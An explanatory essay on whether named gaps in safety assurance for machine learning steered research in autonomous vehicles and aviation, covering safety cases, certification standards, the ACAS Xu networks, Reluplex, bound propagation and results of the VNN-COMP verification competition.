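# Whether gaps in safety assurance steered research on machine learning in autonomous vehicles and aviation

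## Why machine learning leaves gaps in safety arguments

In machine learning, developers build software by fitting a mathematical model to examples of a task instead of writing out its rules. Makers of cars and aircraft want it mostly for tasks whose rules are hard to write, above all finding pedestrians, lane markings or runways in camera images. Before a system that uses machine learning carries people, its makers have to show that it is acceptably safe, which engineers call safety assurance. The methods for doing this developed around software that people write line by line. They are poorly suited to learned components, the parts of a system that get their behaviour from training on data.

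Since 2017 several bodies have set out the evidence needed to assure a learned component. The main ones are DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department; Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards organisation; the University of York in England; and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Each called for evidence that nobody could yet supply in full. The question is whether those gaps steered research on verifying and testing machine learning, whether that research produced evidence an assessor could accept, and how long that took. Answering this requires knowing what a gap in a safety argument looks like.

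### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers start with one broad claim and split it into narrower ones until a test result, an analysis or a review can support each directly.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a car approaching a pedestrian crossing as a running example. The requirements below are slightly shortened from that paper. The evidence is what a developer might plausibly offer.

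- Top claim: when the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector identifies pedestrians on or close to it, in their correct position.
  - It detects any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Evidence: results on labelled pictures that the developers kept out of training.
  - It places each person within 5 pixels of the true position. Evidence: the same pictures, measured against hand-drawn labels.
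  - It performs as required across the range of lighting that the car will meet. Evidence: test pictures taken in sun, under cloud, by headlight and by street light.
  - It identifies a person irrespective of pose. Evidence: none that suffices.

The last claim is hard to support because of the word "irrespective". People crouch, push bicycles, carry children on their shoulders and fall over in the road. A test set contains some of these poses, and good results on them support the claim only if there is a reason to expect similar results on the untested poses. Without that reason, the safety case has an evidence gap, which is a claim that it needs but that no available method can yet support well enough.

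Safety engineers often draw safety arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format. Claims appear as "goals", the reasoning that splits them into smaller claims appears as "strategies", and evidence appears at the ends of the branches. A diamond under an element means that it still needs to be developed. Hawkins and colleagues also place black squares where a reader needs separate grounds for confidence. In their template for a learned component, the squares concern the training data and the learning process, the two areas where conventional software has nothing comparable to examine.

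Even the well-supported claims in the example do less to show that the car is safe than they seem to. A model with an accuracy of 0.93 gets seven answers in a hundred wrong, so the car's safety has to depend partly on something else, such as a second sensor that does not use machine learning. Misreading a 40 mph limit as 70 also does much more harm than misreading it as 30, but both errors lower the accuracy score by the same amount. The labels can be wrong too. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which the same model made 30% fewer errors, in relative terms, when three specialists settled the labels by discussion instead of majority vote.

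### How conventional software earns approval

Aviation has the strictest version of the older approach. Engineers list the ways each aircraft function can fail and grade the consequences from catastrophic to no safety effect. The grade determines the software's design assurance level (DAL), from A for catastrophic to E for no safety effect. Software at a higher level must meet more objectives and undergo more independent checking.

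An application's assurance level depends on its use, not its technology. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes a neural network that recognises which kind of LED someone has connected to an aircraft's electronics. The application is DAL D for cabin lighting but DAL A for emergency lighting, because passengers may need those lights to get out.

Once software has a level, its developers follow DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) examines the standard's objectives one by one to see which of them a neural network could meet. Under the standard, developers write high-level requirements (what the software must do), refine them into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and keep links in both directions between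 requirements, source code and tests. An auditor can then trace any line of code to the requirement it serves, or any requirement to the code that implements it.

The other habit is structural coverage. After running tests derived from the requirements, engineers measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. If no test enters a branch that silences a warning below a certain altitude, for example, then the tests or the requirements are incomplete, or the code does something nobody asked for. The strictest level, modified condition/decision coverage, also requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can independently change the decision's outcome. Coverage is a good way to find code that should not be there, but it does not prove the software correct.

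ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, takes a related approach. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could occur, and how well the driver or others could avoid it. These ratings determine an integrity level from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding), which sets how rigorously the team must specify and test the software.

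Two premises of ISO 26262 fit an automated pedestrian detector poorly. The standard covers malfunctions, but a detector can miss a pedestrian even when all its hardware and software work as designed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with such failures. ISO 26262's rating for avoidable harm also assumes that someone is driving. Semiconductor Engineering's *UL 4600*, a short entry written before the UL 4600 standard was final, gives the removal of the driver as a main reason for a different kind of automotive standard.

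### What fails when a trained network replaces the code

*Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), a briefing for researchers interested in the DARPA program that Neema managed, compares two braking systems. Engineers can assure the safety of the first, which passes a driver's pedal press to the brakes electronically. According to Neema, they could not do this for the second, which brakes by itself to avoid a collision, using a camera, a trained neural network and a controller that learns how the car responds.

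Machine learning leaves gaps in safety arguments because of how neural networks work. Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by stored values called weights, adds up the products and passes the results on. Training adjusts the weights, often millions of them, until the outputs match the labelled examples. In the systems that regulators currently consider, developers freeze the weights before the product enters service.

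The first gap is the lack of low-level requirements. Developers don't specify how a pedestrian differs from a lamp post in pixels, and if they could, they would have little reason to train a network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the intended behaviour emerges from training instead of from "shall" statements. Hawkins and colleagues note that machine-learning developers often find this looseness appealing. It is a serious weakness for rare events such as accidents, because the training examples may include hardly any of them.

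Neural networks also lack traceability. An engineer can read every weight in a network, but no single weight represents "pedestrian" or "crossing", and the engineer cannot trace a requirement about crossings to a particular set of weights. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to map automatically tuned values to the functions they implement, and conclude that a network cannot meet the traceability objectives of DO-178C.

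Structural coverage fails because a network passes it too easily. The program that runs a network has very few branches, so every picture goes through the same multiplications and additions in the same order. Dmitriev and colleagues quote an earlier study in which one randomly chosen test input reached 100% code coverage. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, also observe that one test case can be enough for full coverage. A developer could therefore achieve full coverage and learn almost nothing about what the network does with the next picture. Bezzecchi and colleagues' list of difficulties follows concerns that the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE published jointly in 2021.

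How much this matters depends on the DAL. At level D, Dmitriev and colleagues treat the finished network as a set of low-level requirements. DO-178C applies no objectives to low-level requirements at that level, so the steps that machine learning breaks are not required. This reading of the standard is legitimate and useful for minor functions, but it avoids the problem without solving it, and it does not work at level C, where those objectives apply. In the 2024 issue of its guidance on machine learning, EASA set a slightly higher limit. It would at first accept no learned constituent containing items at level A or B, partly because ways of meeting some objectives at the highest levels did not yet exist.

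Extensive testing does little to solve this problem. In principle, developers could drive a car until its accident record matched that of human drivers, without looking inside the network. But DARPA (2017) judged that relying on such testing alone would be prohibitive, since it could take millions of trials over decades, and had little confidence in simulation for rare and severe events. Neema's briefing cited an estimate from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that the testing would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion.

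### Four gaps that recur

Because inspecting the code reveals little, the safety argument has to rest on data and measured behaviour. Different lists of the gaps in such arguments repeatedly include the same four. All four refer to the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which developers intend a system or learned component to work. For the pedestrian detector, the ODD might include daylight and street lighting, wet and dry roads, and a camera at windscreen height. EASA's definition also covers how often each condition occurs and how the conditions depend on one another, as glare depends on the time of day.

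Completeness of data concerns whether the examples cover the whole ODD. Light, weather, clothing, pose, distance and background all vary, and ten such factors with five values each give almost ten million combinations. No data set can include them all, so someone has to decide how much is enough. EASA calls a data set complete if it covers the ODD "sufficiently", as defined in the project's own data quality requirements. The developer must therefore justify the threshold, and assessors have no settled method for judging that justification. Even a large data set can be unbalanced. Hawkins and colleagues mention a DeepMind model for predicting kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from male patients.

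Generalisation is how well performance measured on sampled data carries over to data the model has not seen. The 0.93 in the example describes one set of pictures, but the safety case has to cover the pictures the camera will take next winter. Keeping a separate set of data for verification, as Hawkins and colleagues require, guards against a network that has merely memorised its training examples, but it helps much less with errors too rare to appear in that set. EASA uses the term only for new data from the same distribution as the training data, which is the easier case, and still asks for a figure for how far real performance might fall below measured performance.

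Robustness means acceptable performance when inputs are disturbed, unusual or hostile, for example because of a smear on the lens, a flooded road, a failing sensor or a pattern designed to fool the network. In EASA's example of an attack, images projected onto a runway could make a landing aid warn the pilot of an object that is not there. Testers can try thousands of disturbances, but the claim in the safety case usually covers every disturbance up to some size, and a network that withstands one smear may fail on another that looks the same to a person. Definitions of robustness also differ, so two developers can both report it and have shown different things. EASA counts generalisation as one part of robustness, while Hawkins and colleagues use the term to mean good performance on inputs that differ from the training data but resemble it.

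Behaviour outside the ODD is also hard to assure, because a typical image network returns an output for any picture of the right size. If the picture shows a blizzard and the training data contained none, the network still returns an output, and its confidence score may be as high as for a familiar picture. Conventional software can reject an altitude below zero with a line of code, but no such simple check separates familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. Developers can add a runtime monitor, a separate check that watches the learned component in operation and triggers a safe response, but the safety case then needs evidence that the monitor detects the blizzard.

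The description of the ODD may also be incomplete. EASA uses "novelty" for data that falls inside the ODD as written but would have fallen outside it if the developers had thought to include one more parameter. If they listed light and weather but forgot cracks in the windscreen, a monitor that checks only the listed parameters would accept a picture taken through a cracked windscreen.

### Who set out the requirements

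In August 2017, DARPA announced its Assured Autonomy program for military vehicles and aircraft, arguing that existing safety standards do not extend to highly autonomous systems that learn. DARPA planned it as a research program from the outset and expected to make multiple awards in each of four technical areas, over three phases totalling 48 months.

Underwriters Laboratories (2020) published UL 4600, a safety standard for developers of vehicles that drive with no human supervision, on 1 April 2020. Companies buy and apply the standard; it is not a grant scheme. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the 281-page document covers the quality of the safety argument and does not prescribe the technology or the tests. A third edition in 2023 added autonomous trucks.

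The University of York issued AMLAS in February 2021 as guidance for safety engineers and machine-learning developers. It takes a learned component through six stages, from scoping to deployment. The programme behind it had begun three years earlier, in January 2018, with £10 million from the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity, and £2 million from the university. According to the university's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, the programme funded 26 demonstrator projects before it closed in 2023.

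EASA's guidance is for companies that will seek its approval for aviation products and services. EASA issued it as concept papers in December 2021 and March 2024, and proposed a third issue in June 2026, on which it took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The papers are not yet binding rules. In the 2024 issue, EASA wrote that it would complete its list of anticipated means of compliance, the methods it expects to accept as showing that an objective is met, partly from the results of MLEAP, a project funded by the European Union's Horizon Europe research programme. The project studied generalisation, the completeness and representativeness of data, and robustness (EASA, 2026).

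## The view that naming gaps directs research

In one view, safety engineers set the agenda for machine-learning research. They write down what a safety case needs, which shows researchers which problems to work on, and the results are then used as evidence. DARPA, EASA and York all planned their work on roughly this basis.

### Programs built on the idea

DARPA's plan was the most explicit. When it announced the program, DARPA said researchers would build tools to provide "foundational evidence that a system can satisfy explicitly stated functional and safety goals". For a conventional system, engineers verify and test a model of the design and put the results into the safety case. For a system that learns, Neema called for new kinds of simulation, testing and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a given set). The results would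 count only as "conditional evidence". Some teams would prove properties under assumptions, and others would build monitors to check during operation that the assumptions still held. For example, a proof that an unmanned boat keeps clear of other vessels might depend on its cameras seeing them from 500 metres, so a monitor would have to detect when fog prevented this.

Another group of teams would write the safety cases. Neema's briefing made these teams responsible for guiding the verification and monitoring teams and assembling the evidence into a coherent case. The verification teams had to supply evidence that the safety-case teams could use. The safety argument was therefore meant to shape the research while it was under way.

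EASA had a different kind of leverage, because companies need its approval. According to EASA, its 2021 concept paper identified areas "in which further research is necessary", and the agency tailored the MLEAP project to the paper's most challenging objectives. The 2024 edition, EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, lists three sources for completing the means of compliance: research results, discussions during certification projects and the progress of industry standards. York both published a method for building safety cases and paid for projects on the safety of autonomous systems.

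The same idea has since spread to research on advanced AI. The alignment team at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, plans to sketch safety cases for AI systems that are not under human control. The institute intends to use the sketches to find "specific holes and gaps in current approaches" and expects to restate many of these gaps as well-defined problems in existing fields, such as theoretical computer science.

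This approach is appealing because a safety case contains information that researchers otherwise lack: which property matters, over what range of conditions, and how strong the evidence has to be. Without it, a specialist in neural networks has many properties to prove or test, and will tend to choose ones that are easy to state.

### From an unsupported claim to a research result

The mechanism has five steps, each of which can fail. Engineers write the safety argument, find a claim they cannot support, restate it as a research question, get the work funded, and put the result back into the argument. For the pedestrian detector, the claim about people "irrespective of pose" might lead to a project on how to sample human postures. The resulting method might then justify a set of test images that the safety case can cite.

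Engineers writing a safety argument can find gaps only in the claims they include. If nobody thinks of cracked windscreens, no claim covers them and no research follows. The gaps in the safety case for a simplified demonstrator may also differ from the ones that delay a product.

Engineers can also overlook an unsupported claim because they have evidence that looks adequate, such as full code coverage from a single test. In other cases, they can remove the gap without doing any research. For example, a carmaker could add a radar that makes the car stop for any large object in the road, whatever its pose, and then make a weaker claim about the camera. That may be good engineering, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to study pose.

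Restating the claim is probably the hardest step, because pose is harder to define mathematically than a small change in each pixel's brightness. A researcher might prove that the detector's output stays the same when every pixel changes by up to 2%, and report progress on robustness. But that proof would not show that the detector still works when a person crouches to tie a shoelace, which changes many pixels by far more than 2%.

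A gap can go unfunded because the people who find it often do not control the money. EASA's research budget came from the European Commission under broad headings, which EASA had to turn into narrower questions. The European Commission's *European Union Contribution Agreement with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency*, signed in February 2022, provided up to €14.2 million for six topics, including runway safety and pilots' health. Machine learning appears as an example under the digital transformation of aviation, and artificial intelligence appears in a list of new technologies, but the descriptions of the six topics do not mention generalisation or robustness.

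Even good results may leave the original safety claim unsupported, as when a method works on a small network under assumptions that no real road satisfies. A regulator that pays for research is also not obliged to accept the results. MLEAP's final report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), carries a disclaimer that it expresses the contractors' opinion and does not bind the agency.

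### A criticism from systems engineering

In *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2022), Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella question whether the field can find its gaps without more coordination. They wrote partly for officials who buy and test autonomous systems, and one of the three works at the US Army Research Laboratory. They credit DARPA's program with advances in formal methods and runtime monitoring, but argue that "a systematic approach to identify outstanding gaps will remain unclear" unless the community coordinates its efforts to understand how such methods fit into systems engineering, the wider process of specifying, building, testing and maintaining a system.

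One team might prove a property of a network, another might generate difficult test scenarios, and a third might monitor the network in use. A safety case could include all three kinds of work, but to see what it lacks, a buyer has to know which stage of the system's life each method serves, whether it needs access to the system's internals, and whether it applies to one component or the whole vehicle. Ellis and colleagues add that no framework exists for judging how thorough and effective the techniques are.

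Ellis and colleagues' own contribution is to sort the techniques using the V-model, a standard diagram of engineering in which design runs down one side of a V and testing runs up the other. They group the techniques by whether they help with developing a system, acquiring it or sustaining it in service, and conclude from the number of works they cite that most research has gone into development. The counts support this less well than they first appear to, since the paper cites 26 works on development, 24 on acquisition and 10 on sustainment. Sustainment clearly trails, but acquisition falls well behind only if its eight standards and frameworks are left out. The paper also describes the mapping as preliminary, so the totals partly reflect what Ellis and colleagues chose to include.

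The criticism is mainly about finding gaps, and it leaves open whether known gaps influence research. DARPA's plan partly answered the criticism by giving the safety-case teams a coordinating role, but only within the program. EASA had also begun to fit methods into an engineering process. Its guidance turns the V-shaped development process into a W by adding steps for managing data, training a model and verifying the result, and EASA's final report on MLEAP assigns each of the project's technical tasks to particular steps. Ellis and colleagues discuss UL 4600 but not EASA's guidance or AMLAS, both of which had appeared by the end of 2021. Nobody appears to have published a reply to their criticism.

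### What would count as proof of influence

Evidence that a named gap influenced research runs from weak to strong. Every kind has at least one other possible explanation.

| Evidence | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| A paper cites the framework | The researchers wanted a practical motivation for work they would have done anyway |
| The research starts after the gap is named | The field was already growing, or someone else had named the gap earlier |
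| A funding call quotes the gap | The funder had already chosen the topic, or applicants relabelled existing work |
| The result changes the framework | The framework's editors adopted a result that arose independently |
| An assessor accepts the result | The method was useful, whatever prompted it |

The last two rows are strong evidence that research was useful. They show that the gap caused the research only if there is also evidence linking the gap to the start of the research, such as a funding call or a record of researchers changing their plans. The best proof would be a record of every step from the claim in the safety case to the assessor's decision.

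Citations are weak evidence that a named gap prompted the research, because researchers can draw the connection afterwards. Ellis and colleagues write that automated searches for difficult test cases can produce evidence for or against a safety case under UL 4600. One of the tools they cite, the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, appeared in a 2017 article. Underwriters Laboratories did not publish UL 4600 until 2020, so the published standard cannot have prompted the tool, though the tool may well provide good evidence.

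Timing is not much better as evidence, partly because it is hard to say when anyone first named a gap. Neema's briefing quotes a Pentagon strategy report from May 2015 that called for a fundamental change in how the military verifies autonomous systems. A project begun in 2016 would therefore count as a response to the Pentagon's report but not to DARPA's program. York's funding programme began three years before AMLAS appeared, so its earliest projects could not have been responding to the finished method, though they may have helped to shape it. A more informative test would compare research on a named gap with research on a similar problem that no framework mentioned. If both grew at the same rate, naming the gap probably made little difference.

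A funding call is better evidence, because it ties money to a stated need. Inxelo Technologies' *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2021), a company's copy of an EASA notice, describes a €1.5 million project to identify "concrete means of compliance" with the agency's learning assurance objectives. The wording comes straight from the framework. It is less clear whether the guidance came before the project. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP)*, a leaflet, dates the first concept paper to April 2021, three months before Inxelo posted the notice, but the call's reference number, EASA.2020.HVP.18, includes the year 2020. EASA may have planned the project while it was still working out the guidance. In that case the need for evidence could still have driven the research, but the published list of gaps would have had less influence.

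In the December 2021 edition of *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, EASA said it would complete its means of compliance from certification projects and industry standards, and did not include research among these sources. It added research results in its 2023 consultation draft, but MLEAP was already under way, so the addition cannot have launched the project. The addition is better evidence that EASA meant to use the project's results, and EASA reports that it had already used preliminary findings in the draft. To judge how much those findings mattered, one would have to trace particular changes in the text to particular findings.

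The University of York credits its demonstrator projects with influencing changes to regulation and policy. This is weak evidence because it is a general statement by the programme about itself. It would be strong evidence if the university named both a rule that changed and the project behind the change.

### Four stages of evidence

Influence and progress are separate questions. A project might owe its existence to a named gap and produce only a paper that nobody uses, while a method developed for other reasons might help to get an aircraft approved. Four stages of evidence measure how far a method has come:

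1. Researchers publish the method, often with results on a small or standard data set.
2. Someone tries it on a realistic use case, with data and operating conditions close to those of an actual product.
3. A regulator or standards body writes it into guidance as a way of meeting an objective.
4. An assessor accepts its results in a decision to approve or deploy a system.

Trials in the second stage vary widely in realism. According to Ellis and colleagues, a Boeing team in DARPA's program implemented runtime monitoring in a flight simulator. A simulator is far more realistic than a test on pictures of handwritten digits, but it reproduces only the failures and weather that its builders thought to include. The value of a trial depends on how closely it resembles the conditions in the safety claim.

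Issuing guidance is also different from accepting a method. EASA says that its 2024 concept paper does not guarantee approval. The agency can, however, apply the material to an individual product through a Certification Review Item, a document that records how the regulator and the applicant will settle a certification issue. If EASA approved the product on that basis, the method would have reached the fourth stage, at least for that use. Approval for a low-risk function would still be weak grounds for using the same method on a function whose failure could be catastrophic.

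The stages do not have to come in this order. A regulator can accept a method for one product and write general guidance later, and a company can rely on a method it never publishes.

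## The view that techniques come first: neural network verification

Research could also shape safety frameworks. Researchers may work on whatever their tools have recently made possible, and the bodies that write the frameworks may then describe the results as evidence a safety case can use. A published list of gaps would then mostly record what the field can nearly do. Nobody seems to defend this as a general theory of safety research, but it fits enough of the history to need testing.

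If safety cases direct research, researchers are likely to focus on the claims that matter most for safety, even when those are awkward to state mathematically. If techniques come first, researchers are likely to focus on properties that are easy to state, and to develop important methods before any framework calls for them. Formal verification of neural networks is a good test case because it has an early landmark, public test problems and a yearly competition with published scores.

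### A table too large for the aircraft

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers scored each possible manoeuvre in advance for millions of situations and stored the scores in a table. Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The system can advise "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

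The table was too big for older certified avionics, which needed one under about 120 MB. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the original at hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning it out by a factor of 180 still left 600 million numbers, which took up more than 2 GB. Modern hardware could hold the table, but certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive.

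Julian and his co-authors first tried decision trees. Trees of up to 100 MB gave different advice from the table in over 6% of situations. A neural network needed only 2.4 MB, but ordinary training often changed which manoeuvre scored best, even when the scores were nearly right. They penalised the network more heavily for scoring the best manoeuvre too low or the others too high. This raised the share of turning advice that the network preserved from 72–74% to 90–94%. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final set of networks had slightly fewer near mid-air collisions than the table (1.45 per 10,000 encounters against 1.47), though it reversed the direction of a turn a little more often.

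The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, sponsored this work. Certification therefore helped to create the ACAS Xu networks, but it did so through a limit on memory. Researchers did not ask how to prove anything about the networks until the networks existed.

### What Reluplex proved

Even 10 million simulated encounters leave some situations untested. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented *Reluplex*, an algorithm that could rule out bad advice across a range of situations. They applied it to a prototype made up of 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advice and a rounded value for the time to loss of vertical separation. Each network had five inputs, five outputs and 300 hidden neurons in six layers. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons.

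The team wrote down ten properties that the networks ought to have, and Reluplex searched for an input that would violate each one. Half a dozen of them show the range of results:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41; time ran out on 4 | 110 hours |
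| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all | 8 hours and 3 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Time ran out | – |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample found | 11 hours |

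The counterexample was an input on which the network's output differed from the original table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, so Reluplex confirmed a known fault, which the team planned to fix by retraining. Another property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring option when the intruder is distant and slow, failed on 35 of the 36 networks checked. Katz and colleagues decided that the networks were behaving acceptably, because they have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, which meant that the property was wrong. Writing a correct requirement was hard even for a system with five inputs and a reference table for comparison.

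A certification question did prompt at least this case study. Katz and colleagues wrote that proving that no input in a given set can cause an erroneous alert is paramount for certification. They noted that an earlier approach, testing on 1.5 million simulated encounters, could not prove this. Julian and Kochenderfer, two of the paper's five authors, had also built the compressed networks. The acknowledgments in the extended version of the paper list a grant from Intel and an FAA official's comments and support.

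However, no published framework can have prompted it. *Reluplex* first appeared in February 2017, six months before DARPA announced Assured Autonomy and about three years before UL 4600. The dates support the techniques-first view over the view that lists of gaps steer research, but they don't show that researchers were indifferent to safety needs, since in this case the need came directly from engineers with a particular product.

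By then the method had reached the second stage of evidence, a trial on a realistic use case. Julian and his co-authors wrote in 2018 that using neural networks in safety-critical certified avionics would be unprecedented, and that Reluplex might later offer a route to certification. ACAS Xu became a standard test problem, and EASA's MLEAP project later used it in its experiments.

### How a verifier works through a network

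The ACAS Xu networks use a common type of neuron called a rectified linear unit (ReLU). It adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. The neuron is called active in the first case and inactive in the second. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula, which standard methods can analyse quickly.

A verifier takes a network, a range of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. It searches for a counterexample, an input in the range whose output lacks the property. If it shows that none exists, it has proved that the property holds for every input in the range.

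The obvious method is case splitting, which tries each combination of active and inactive neurons in turn. With 300 neurons there are 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Reluplex gained its speed by delaying the splits. It let a neuron's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, then repaired them, and split into two cases only after repairing the same neuron five times. After splitting on about 10% of the neurons, it could often determine whether each of the others was active or inactive by calculating the range of values it could take.

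That last calculation, bound propagation, is now central to the best tools. It can be done by hand on a network with two hidden neurons, adapted here from an example in *Reluplex*. The input *x* is a car's position in metres from the centre of its lane, negative to the left and positive to the right. The first neuron computes max(0, *x*), the second computes max(0, −*x*), and the output is their sum, which is the car's distance from the centre on either side.

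Suppose the safety case claims that the output never exceeds 1.5 when *x* is between −1 and 1. This is true, since the output cannot exceed 1. A verifier can try to show it in several ways:

1. **Interval bounds.** The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, and so does the second's. Their sum lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the result is inconclusive. The calculation has ignored the fact that the two neurons can't both output 1 for the same *x*.
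2. **Splitting.** If *x* is between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs 0 and the sum is at most 1. If *x* is between −1 and 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the sum is again at most 1. Both cases satisfy the claim, so the verifier has proved it.
3. **Linear bounds.** Over the whole range, the first neuron's output is at most (*x* + 1)/2 and the second's is at most (1 − *x*)/2. When the verifier adds these, *x* cancels and leaves 1. This proves the claim without any splitting.

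Linear bounds work better here because they represent how each neuron depends on the input. But in larger networks they also become loose after enough layers. Leading tools therefore calculate linear bounds, split the problem where the answer is inconclusive, and repeat. This method, called branch and bound, suits graphics processors because they can work on many cases at once.

A complete method always reaches a yes or no answer, given enough time. An incomplete one may stop with "unknown", as interval bounds did in the example. Bound propagation becomes complete for ReLU networks if splits are added until every neuron is fixed as active or inactive. Many tools also begin with a quick search for a counterexample, which would disprove the property, but a failed search doesn't prove that the property holds.

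An incomplete method can still be sound, meaning that it never "proves" a false claim. Soundness matters more to an assessor than completeness, but rounding errors can undermine it. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) reported in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* that few or none of the tools entered by then were sound when computer rounding was taken into account.

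### Seven rounds of competition

Researchers started VNN-COMP in 2020 to compare their tools on the same problems. The problems come in related sets called benchmarks. For each problem, a tool has to prove a property or find a counterexample within a time limit. In 2026, tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

| Year | Tools or teams | Scored benchmarks | Largest network (parameters) | Winner |
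|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 0.86 million | None declared |
| 2021 | 12 | 8 | 42 million | α,β-CROWN |
| 2022 | 11 | 12 | 138 million | α,β-CROWN |
| 2026 | 13 | 30 | 138 million | α,β-CROWN |

α,β-CROWN, from a group of mainly American universities, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It also won in 2025, ahead of George Mason University's NeuralSAT, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

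*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports the results of the latest round. The winning tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. In 2017, Reluplex had taken days to solve some of those problems and had failed to solve others.

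The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 92% without a wrong answer. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. If two people can now build a leading verifier that quickly, a shortage of tools is probably not holding this research back.

It is hard to tell how much progress the 94% represents, because the benchmarks change each year and teams may tune their tools to them. Results vary widely by problem. On image classifiers trained to make proofs possible, the winner settled only 38 of 60 problems, although the organisers had deliberately included hard ones. On three networks that recognise traffic signs, the winner found counterexamples to 36 of 45 robustness claims, and no tool proved any of the other nine.

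An assessor would also want to know how far to trust the answers. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Some errors could go unnoticed. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in a benchmark on vision transformers, a newer type of image network, while the winner reported proofs for 123. ACT received full marks because nobody produced a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples and warned that it might not expose unsound tools. The organisers' long-term remedy is to make each tool output a proof that a separate program can check.

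How the competition chooses its problems fits the techniques-first view well. A benchmark enters the main track only if at least half the participating teams vote for it, so the people who build the tools decide which problems count most. Proposers also simplify their networks to suit the tools. The vision transformers have far fewer layers than usual, and the object detector is a version of YOLO with its main part replaced by a much smaller network. Brix and colleagues advised proposers to avoid tasks so hard that no participant can solve any of them. This is sensible for a competition, but it favours problems close to what the tools can already solve.

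Industry has also had some influence. Collins Aerospace, which wanted closer contact between verification researchers and the aerospace industry, proposed a benchmark based on networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. Its proposal cites a 2023 report on formal methods that the company wrote with EASA. Some of the properties to be verified are practical engineering requirements, such as keeping the estimate within an expected range when the sensor readings are within given limits. By 2026, seven tools could settle all 62 problems. In this case researchers did work on a need that came from certification, although the networks have at most 262,000 parameters and take sensor readings as input, not camera images.

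DARPA's part is harder to judge. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, a later briefing than Neema's, lists a neural network verification competition among the program's results. This is almost certainly VNN-COMP, since Brix and colleagues acknowledge an Assured Autonomy contract, along with money from the Air Force, the Navy and the National Science Foundation. The competition began three years after DARPA announced the program, and the program may well have helped to bring it about. But DARPA's support is weak evidence that safety cases determined the competition's questions, because the first round used ACAS Xu, handwritten digits and a standard collection of small photographs, all of which researchers were already using.

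### Proofs about small neighbourhoods

Most work on image networks concerns local robustness, which *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes as the most widely studied property in the field. The researcher picks a small number ε and an image that the network classifies correctly. The property holds if the network assigns the same class to every image in which each pixel value differs from the original's by at most ε. In symbols, if the original image *x*<sub>0</sub> belongs to class *c*, then every *x* with ‖*x* − *x*<sub>0</sub>‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ ε must also receive class *c*.

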